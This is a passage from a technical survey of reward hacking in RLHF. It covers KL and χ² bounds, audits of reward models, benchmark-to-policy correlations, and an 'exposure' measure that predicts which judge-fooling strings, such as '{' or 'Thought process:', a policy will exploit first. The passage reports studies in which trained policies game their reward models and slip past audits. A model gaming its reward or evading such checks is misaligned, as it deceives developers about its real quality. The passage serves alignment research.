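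That is reassuring about one failure, in which a policy gains an enormous average score from very rare outputs. It doesn't rule out the collapses described earlier, where the policy wrote the exploit nearly every time and moved far from the reference policy. A sample of 16,000 texts will also usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats. The 218-nat loop would never appear in the sample, but it could still be the best response at β = 0.1.

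The formal definition of a heavy tail is also of limited use for a real reward model, whose scores have a maximum and so can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Whether optimization favors an exploit depends on the exploit's own score and penalty at the β in use, and we can infer little about either from the general shape of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which wouldn't happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. They favor the explanation that errors and quality are dependent.

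They also stress that the low-divergence policies in their proofs are only some of the policies that score highly, and that training may lead to others. To test whether training could produce the failure, they deliberately built in a heavy-tailed error. They used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on a reward model's score plus a bonus based on how many times "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty during the run to aim for a small divergence. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later its responses were mostly that word, and the reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

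Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a milder version with GRPO in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which exaggerates the extremes but preserves the ranking of responses. An audit of ranking accuracy would therefore have given identical results for the original and altered rewards. With β at 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

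In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack a public reward model, with its rewards unchanged, by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. This attack is very different from ordinary training, and the second model is an imperfect judge of such text. But the heavy tail appeared among responses from a policy optimized for high scores, and samples from an untrained policy, like those Kwa and colleagues tested, can't represent such responses.

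## Can any measurement on a fixed set of responses rule out an exploit?

Measurements on a fixed set of responses can rule out an exploit only if there is also a limit on how far training will move the policy. Without that limit, a reward model can get perfect results on the set, and training against it can still produce a policy that writes nothing but the exploit.

### What a clean sample rules out

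Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 responses, and an auditor samples 2,000 of its responses and checks each one by hand. The chance that the exploit appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^2,000 ≈ 2%.

Training takes many more samples. A modest run of 600 updates with 128 responses each takes 76,800, and the chance that they include the exploit is about 54%, even if the exploit never becomes more common along the way. The run is therefore about 27 times as likely as the audit to come across it. (How many rewarded samples an exploit needs before it spreads is a separate question.)

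If none of the 2,000 responses is an exploit, the auditor can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 0.15% of the reference policy's output. If they were more common, the sample would have had a more than 95% chance of containing at least one. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 responses and find no exploits.

Even that limit applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. Suppose the exploit scores 2 points higher than ordinary responses and β is 0.1. The formula in the previous section then gives the best policy's odds of writing the exploit as 10⁻⁵ · e^20, or about 4,850 to 1. The exploit would make up more than 99.9% of that policy's responses, but 98% of such audits would miss it.

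Christian and colleagues scored every possible single-token response, but this is impossible for responses of 2,048 tokens, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^10,460 of them. Nearly all are gibberish, and a reward model presumably gives similar scores to large groups of them. An auditor could therefore test kinds of response instead of individual ones, but the audit would depend on the auditor having thought of the right kinds.

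### Low average error and high regret

An auditor could measure the reward model's average error instead of counting exploits. But Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small average error doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in quality between the policy that training produces and the best available one. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes this when comparing their result with its own.

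Suppose quality and score both run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except for one exploit, which has a quality of 0 and a score of 1. The best ordinary response has a quality of 0.9. If the exploit makes up one in 100,000 of the audited responses, the average error is 0.00001. A policy that maximizes the score still produces only the exploit, so its regret is 0.9. If the exploit were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.9.

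A small average error does guarantee low regret if the audit distribution gives every possible response enough probability. Suppose each response has probability at least p and the average error is ε. A policy that maximizes the score chooses a worse response over the best one only if the errors on the two add up to at least the difference in their quality. Those errors contribute at least p times their sum to the average, so the regret is at most ε/p. In the example, this limit is 1, close to the actual regret of 0.9.

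A language model can't meet the condition in practice. Probabilities add up to 1, so with 10^10,460 possible responses, p can't be larger than 10^−10,460, and ε would have to be even smaller.

A KL penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because Fluri and colleagues also found cases where a policy optimized with the penalty has high regret even though the reward model's error is small. The risk arises when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

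### Correlations that break down

Another natural measurement is correlation with the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if this correlation, r, is positive on the behavior of some base policy. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy.

A proxy reward can track the true reward under ordinary behavior and still be exploited under optimization. In a traffic simulator, researchers rewarded a few autonomous cars for the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The researchers saw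 the same pattern in four other environments, including one with a language model, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. That reward fell from 16.37 for the base policy to 9.16 after optimization without a penalty.

They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. It uses the χ² divergence, which for single responses is

χ² = average of π(y) / π_base(y) − 1,

where the average is over responses y from the new policy π. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the bound is

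gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Suppose r is 0.8, the score rises by 1.5 standard deviations, and χ² is 4. The true reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the policy instead writes the one-in-100,000 exploit half the time, χ² is about 25,000, and the score would have to rise by more than 95 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

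The KL divergence of that second policy is only about 5 nats, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a χ² penalty. The difference was small in their language model test, where the true reward at the best setting of each penalty was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL.

The bound depends on the correlation over every response the base policy might write. An auditor can only estimate this correlation from a sample, and if the sample misses a rare response with an enormous score, the estimate will be too high.

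### One audit, four outcomes

Developers who find a bias in a reward model often correct the scores and then audit the result. They might subtract the part of the score that depends on length, then check that length no longer predicts the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such check can show whether the correction will help.

The proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality, each measured relative to an average of 0. Only quality matters to the true reward. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

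original score = length + confidence + quality

corrected score = confidence + quality.

On the audit set, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. In the reference policy's responses, they have the same averages and variances, but length may be correlated with the other two.

With normal distributions like these, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the spread of the reference policy's responses and shifts their average. Rewarding length raises average length by 1/β. It also shifts average confidence and average quality, each by 1/β times its correlation with length. The correction removes all these shifts. The table gives the results for four reference policies, with β = 1.

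| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect on confidence |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | A side effect on confidence and worse answers |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection, with worse answers |

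The audit set, the reward model, the correction, the true reward and β are the same in every row, so any statistic that an auditor computes from the audit set is also the same, including ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations. Knowing the true quality of every response in the set wouldn't help, because the auditor still wouldn't know how length relates to confidence and quality in the reference policy's own responses.

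Even when the reference policy is fixed, doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy and win rates unchanged but affects the best policy exactly as halving β would. Corrections that remove a bias usually also change the scale of the scores, so a developer who checks only rankings can change the strength of the optimization without noticing. The developer can easily detect this by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

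### Measuring the optimized policy

A second theorem in the paper gives a sufficient set of measurements. The developer optimizes one policy with the original scores and another with the corrected ones, then compares their responses. The changes in average quality and in the other unwanted features identify which of the four outcomes occurred. This is true almost by definition, since those changes distinguish the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

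It also requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of unwanted features. An incomplete list is less serious for a collapse than for a subtle bias. If the policy starts writing gibberish, average quality falls even if gibberish isn't on the list, as long as the quality measure scores it low. But if answers improve overall while acquiring a new bias, only measuring that particular feature will reveal the bias.

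The researchers tested for such a side effect by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. The reward was the score from a public reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty for 600 updates, with β set to 0.02.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
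| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended facts) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on open-ended questions, the policy was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. These problems didn't appear without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them.

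The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. Other studies have found that reward models favor confident answers, but the researchers did not test whether this reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. The rise in confidence is small, and the experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell so far. The size of that fall is also uncertain because each setting had only four policies. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

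Each policy generated only about 2,400 responses during training, at four per update. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses would have had about a 2% chance of appearing, so the side effect almost certainly came from shifts in common behaviors.

In another test, the researchers applied a published length correction to five reward models and used each for best-of-n selection. The correction fits a curve to the relationship between score and length across a whole dataset and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, the average strength of the dataset-wide correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and the average strength of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A fixed audit could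 have caught the remaining bias by computing the correlation within each prompt, so this is evidence against the commonly used dataset-wide correlation, not fixed audits in general.

The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases and finds that none reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for two of those comes from the survey's own tests. Another 12 report that an optimized policy improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 don't measure the quality of an optimized policy. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published measurements can't distinguish a clean success from one with side effects.

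### How far the impossibility results reach

These theorems prove that bad cases exist, not that they are common. The four reference policies have correlations chosen to produce four different outcomes. With other correlations, a correction might succeed nearly every time. In the best-of-n test, another length correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state, improved win rates for four of the five reward models.

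The correlations that the proof relies on occur in practice. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a reward that favors short answers could also encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, though, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave up a correct answer when a user objected.

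The four-outcome theorem is also about correcting a bias that somebody has already named, so it doesn't directly apply to an exploit that nobody has thought of, such as a repeated fragment. The sampling calculation and the example of low error with high regret are more relevant to that kind of exploit.

The theorem also depends on the audit responses coming from a different source than the reference policy, but a developer can often sample them from the reference policy instead. If β is known, the developer can then weight each response by e^(score/β) to estimate the best policy's average length, confidence or quality before training it. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this exception, and the method may work well for common features.

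The estimate is poor when the best policy concentrates on rare responses. In the earlier example, the exploit is missing from 98% of audits of 2,000 responses. A response outside the set gets no weight, so in those audits the estimate would describe a policy that writes ordinary answers, even though the best policy would write almost nothing but the exploit.

### A guarantee from a limited density ratio

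A guarantee becomes possible if training can't make any response too much more common. The density ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If this ratio never exceeds M, an exploit that makes up a share f of the reference policy's responses can make up at most M · f of the trained policy's.

For the best policy under a KL penalty, the ratio is e^(score/β) / Z. Z is the reference policy's average of e^(score/β), which is at least e^(average score/β). So the ratio is at most

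M = e^((highest score − average score)/β).

Suppose a developer restricts all scores to between 0 and 1, and the reference policy's average score on each prompt is 0.5, so no response can score more than 0.5 above the average. If an audit of 2,000 responses from the reference policy finds no exploits, then with 95% confidence, exploits make up less than 0.15% of that policy's responses. The developer can then calculate the following limits before training.

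| β | Largest density ratio | Largest share of exploits after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 100% |

With β at 0.25, a clean audit rules out a collapse onto an exploit, including one that nobody has imagined. This requires an auditor who can recognize any exploit in the sample. The limits hold for the best policy, which a practical algorithm only approximates. But the developer doesn't need to know how the reward model scores the responses that the sample missed, because the cap applies to those scores too.

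A similar calculation limits the total error. Let ε² be the average squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average density ratio over the trained policy's responses, which equals χ² + 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trained policy's average score and average quality differ by at most

√(C · ε²).

If the typical error is 0.1 (ε² = 0.01), a C of 7.4 limits the difference to 0.27, so a policy with an average score of 0.9 would have an average quality of at least 0.63. For best-of-n selection without ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), which gives a limit of 0.29 for 16 samples and 0.71 for 100. Once C reaches 100, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of quality, so it no longer guarantees anything about the policy's average quality.

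Here too the audit can miss rare responses, but capped scores limit how much those responses can add to ε². With 95% confidence, the responses with larger errors than any in the sample make up less than 0.15% of the total, and each has a squared error of at most 1. They therefore add at most 0.0015 to ε², which raises the limit from 0.27 to 0.29, leaving aside the ordinary sampling error in ε². An ordinary pairwise reward model doesn't cap its scores. If it overrates a one-in-100,000 response by 100 points, that response alone adds 0.1 to ε², ten times the value the auditor measured.

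A better algorithm can't entirely remove the dependence on density ratios. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for every method that picks responses using an imperfect reward model and samples from a reference policy, there is a case in which its responses fall short of some better policy by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). Here C can be any feasible value from 16 up and is at least as large as the better policy's average density ratio. With ε² at 0.01 and C at 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. This, too, is a worst case, and they note that bounds based on the average squared error may be conservative.

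Density ratios can be especially pessimistic when a reward model generalizes well. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses a measure of coverage that is never larger than the density ratio and can be smaller. For linear rewards, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) measures coverage by features, much as Zhu and colleagues do. Both papers' guarantees still require the assumed family of reward functions to contain the true one.

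Limiting the KL divergence after training is a weaker safeguard than limiting the density ratio. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that in the worst case a KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a χ² penalty, although the two divergences stay close when the policy can't move far from the reference policy.

Training often uses settings that make all of these guarantees too weak to be useful. The length-penalty experiment, for example, used a β of 0.02, so if the highest score is 1 point above the average, the formula allows a density ratio as high as e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

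## Do reward model benchmarks predict how the trained policy turns out?

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well the model picks answers in best-of-n selection, but a much poorer predictor of how well a policy trained with reinforcement learning will perform. For trained policies, the score separates terrible reward models from decent ones but often fails to rank the decent ones, and it can fail entirely to predict a collapse. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and a later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still calls the relationship poorly understood.

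### One benchmark, two outcomes

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against both uses. For best-of-n, the model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of the responses it selected was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got too many of the 16 right for the choice to matter much.

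They then used PPO to train the same model with 17 of the reward models in turn, mostly with β at 0.05. They measured the outcome as the best checkpoint's average score on nine tests. Before training, the policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
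| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different lineage or training prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 also made the best picks in best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. That reward model and two others in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares the policy's pretraining but was trained differently afterwards. The remaining two in that row shared the policy's lineage but learned from preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO.

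The gap persisted when the researchers reran the mismatched models with a weaker KL penalty. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters so much.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on which reward models are included. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.72 across all 17 models but only 0.21 without the worst one. Without all three deliberately bad models, it is −0.72, because the mismatched models score highest on the benchmark. The benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.91 for all 17 models and still 0.65 without the three bad ones.

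### Two judges with equal scores

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a benchmark failing to predict a policy's collapse. The paper compares two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the judges were right 87.9% and 88.5% of the time, and their scores were also within a point of each other on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference.

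The researchers used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO and identical settings. The policy's response earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed response from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges. On tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy's scores kept improving when it was trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B. The lower scores could come from strange outputs or from ordinary answers that got worse.

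To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons. In their example, someone describes a presentation that went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the more comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could earn reward for bullet points without being comforting. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

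A judge's fidelity score is the share of pairs on which it gives both the right verdict and matching reasons. Across seven judges, fidelity correlated with the trained policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Plain accuracy correlated with those results at 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that difference comes from the RRM-32B run, which collapsed. For the other six judges, the published HelpSteer3 scores give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so accuracy was a reasonable predictor for them. RRM-32B had the lowest fidelity score of the seven on all three benchmarks, so measuring fidelity on fixed responses could have raised suspicion beforehand. But the researchers devised the fidelity score after seeing the collapse, and it only works for judges that give reasons.

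### When the less accurate judge trains the better policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the more accurate kind of judge usually produced the worse policy. They trained judges of five sizes to choose the better of two stories. At each size, one judge reasoned before giving its verdict and the other gave its verdict immediately. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold labels. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often at every size.

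The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate-verdict judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The researchers also trained policies with earlier versions of one reasoning judge, and a version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than the final version, which was 82.3% accurate.

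These results depend heavily on the gold evaluator, which, like the winning judges, gives immediate verdicts and may favor the same kinds of output. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the immediate-verdict policy's story in only 42. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results.

The gold evaluator also did not penalize repeated openings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate-verdict policy at its peak began with the same line. A person reading several stories would notice this at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect how often the policy repeats a line across prompts.

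### Benchmarks that predicted better

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger link between benchmark accuracy and the performance of trained policies. Their benchmark, CARB (spelled CARE where the paper reports these results), covers ten cultures and tests whether reward models pick the most culturally appropriate of four responses. They used GRPO with 17 reward models to train the same starting policy as Malik and colleagues, again with β at 0.05, and evaluated the trained policies on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge.

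CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in those results (r² above 0.6). For M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, r² was below 0.1. A benchmark about culture apparently predicts cultural results better than a general one does, which is useful to a developer who knows what the policy is for. GPT-4o helped to build CARB and also graded two of the three tests, so its preferences could have inflated the correlation on those two. CARB accuracy also correlated with results on the third test, which has fixed answers.

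In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) also claim that their benchmark predicts policy performance better than older ones, but their evidence is weaker. The benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers the response that suits a particular user. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and compared this ranking with how well a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters performed when each model was used for best-of-16 and PPO. An AI judge scored the responses against each user's needs. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while two older personalized benchmarks reached at most 0.14. With only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

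The individual results show how differently the two methods can turn out. The policy's starting score on questions about arts and entertainment was 0.123.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 0.203 | 0.299 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion parameters | 63.2% | 0.150 | 0.007 |

The smaller reward model did slightly worse than guessing on the benchmark, but training with it more than doubled the policy's score. The larger one was more accurate, yet PPO with it reduced the policy's score to near zero. Across three subjects and six reward models, 7 of the 18 PPO scores were below the starting policy's, while none of the best-of-16 scores were. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

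Best-of-16 still ranked the six reward models almost exactly as PPO did (rank correlation 0.94). A low-compute best-of-n trial on the developer's own policy might therefore predict the trained policy's results better than a benchmark does. However, in the data from Malik and colleagues, without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results is −0.54.

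There is also evidence that improving a reward model can improve the policy. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that correcting for wrong labels in the preference data made policies safer after GRPO. On one safety test, two existing correction methods raised the score from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a more accurate reward model raised the policy's accuracy in mathematics by 1.1% to 1.5%. In the same experiments, another reward model did unexpectedly badly because its scores drifted away from the gold scores during training.

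| Study | Benchmark | Reward models | Method | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | Correlation 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | Correlation 0.72, or −0.72 without three bad models |
| Lai and colleagues | RewardBench 2 pairs | 7 | PPO | Eight tests | Correlation 0.38 |
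| Raychev and colleagues | Human-written stories | 10 | Online DPO | Gold evaluator | Less accurate kind of judge better in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | CARB | 17 | GRPO | Three cultural tests | r² above 0.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | M-RewardBench | 17 | GRPO | Three cultural tests | r² below 0.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-16 | AI judge | Rank correlation 0.26 |
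| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | 6 | PPO | AI judge | Rank correlation 0.37 |

### How both findings can hold

Best-of-16 sampling rarely produces a rare exploit, so its results depend almost entirely on how the reward model ranks ordinary responses, which is what a benchmark measures. Short or well-restrained reinforcement learning also stays fairly close to ordinary responses, but longer or less restrained training may move further away from them.

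Malik and colleagues measure each run's outcome by its best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would count as a success.

Even a strong correlation is weak evidence about rare failures. If each reward model had a 5% chance of ruining a run, whatever its benchmark score, a study of 17 reward models would have a 42% chance of seeing no collapse, and it could report an excellent correlation. Seeing none in 17 runs only shows, with 95% confidence, that the collapse rate is below about 16%. Higher accuracy doesn't rule out an exploit either. The fine-tuned math verifier was more accurate than the original, but a policy still exploited it, and one top-ranked reward model gives high scores to gibberish.

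Distance from familiar responses can't explain every failure. The mismatched reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment did badly even at their best checkpoints, with a KL penalty in place and no reported collapse.

### Ruling out noise

Some of the disagreement between studies could be chance. Among the nine well-matched reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, two had the same listed starting model, data and training settings. The policies trained with them still scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two thirds as wide as the range across all nine. The order of the others may therefore mean very little.

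Repeating each training run with several random seeds would help. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studies a different question but uses two checks that would also suit this one. The researchers recomputed their correlations many times with one randomly chosen seed per model, and again with each model left out in turn. In one environment, leaving out a single model lowered a correlation to 0.10.

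The first question about the two judges with equal scores is whether policies collapse in most runs with RRM-32B and in few with Qwen3-14B. If collapses were equally common with both, the contrast would be noise. Even if only some runs with RRM-32B collapsed, the judge could still be at fault, because a policy finds an exploit partly by chance. A researcher could test this by having both judges evaluate outputs from a collapsed run alongside good ordinary answers. If only RRM-32B rated the bad outputs higher, the fault would lie in that judge. If both did, Qwen3-14B would have the same weakness, and the policy trained with it would merely have failed to find it.

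Testing the broader explanation requires saved outputs from several stages of training, with independent quality labels. If the problem is that the policy moves away from responses familiar to the reward model, the reward model's accuracy should fall on later outputs, and fall most in the runs that end badly. Accuracy on those outputs should also predict the final policy better than the benchmark does. If the differences are only noise, neither pattern should appear consistently across seeds. Raychev and colleagues saved outputs every 10 steps, but they could not reliably match the judges' verdicts to individual stories, so they leave the cause of their reversal unresolved.

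## Can strange outputs be listed in advance and tested for?

A developer can list known strange outputs and test a judge on each, and the results can predict which one a policy will exploit first. But these results don't show how many exploits are missing from the list.

The natural response to the weaknesses of fixed audits is to add strange outputs that have already fooled a judge to the audit set. These include "{" and "Thought process:", which policies have collapsed onto, as well as gibberish and fake system messages. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn from such a list before training starts.

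### Exposure

A false-positive rate describes only the judge. However readily a judge accepts a string, the policy can't earn reward for it without writing it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate.

This is the number of rewarded responses with that pattern that the starting policy would produce in an average step.

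The researchers listed 14 families of patterns. Thirteen came from the hand-built answers of Huang and colleagues, and the other consisted of the reasoning openers of Zhao and colleagues. The researchers used one string for each family, except for gibberish, which they generated anew each time. They submitted these answers to seven judges, ranging from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, on 471 math problems.

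The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such things by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families. With 256 responses per step, the total exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every such response. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by the strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the families to create three starting policies.

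They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with no KL penalty. Three of the runs were controls without planted strings. A pattern counted as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor, measured before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | How well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns |
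|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the chance that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5. An ordinary list of false-positive rates does well on this measure, which makes it useful for identifying dangerous strings even though it often gets their order wrong. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest rate in the policy's output. (The 12 runs share only three starting policies, so they aren't fully independent.)

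### Two patterns in one run

The researchers also trained six policies with only two planted patterns each. One of these runs used the patterns "{" and "Thought process:", with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge.

| Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 |

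The policy first exploited "{", starting at step 40, although an auditor who looked only at the judge would have expected "Thought process:" to come first. In the earlier runs, the starting step had been roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so the researchers had predicted step 62, with a 90% range of 33 to 117. In all six runs, they named the right pattern and exploitation began within the predicted range.

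But ten steps after "{" took off, the policy began to exploit "Thought process:" as well, and by the end of the run that pattern had replaced "{". GRPO's group comparison explains the change. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, the average advantage of a pattern is approximately

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

At the start, q was about 0.22, which gives an advantage of 1.1 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy produced "{" almost four times as often as "Thought process:", so "{" spread first despite its smaller advantage. Once nearly every response is "{", q is about 0.69 and the average advantage of "{" is zero, while "Thought process:" still has an advantage of about 0.4.

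Exposure before training therefore predicts only the first exploit. Six of the runs in the study had a later exploit, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

### Harder prompts and single patches

Exposure also doesn't measure how much each reward is worth. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs with planted strings and hard problems, but in none of the 12 with easy problems, where some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit relative to its group was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. An auditor who measures exposure on easier prompts than those in the planned run could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

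A developer might block each dangerous pattern with a rule. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. Exposure predicted the next exploit in three of them, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Blocking one known flaw at a time may therefore help very little.

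### Patterns too rare to measure

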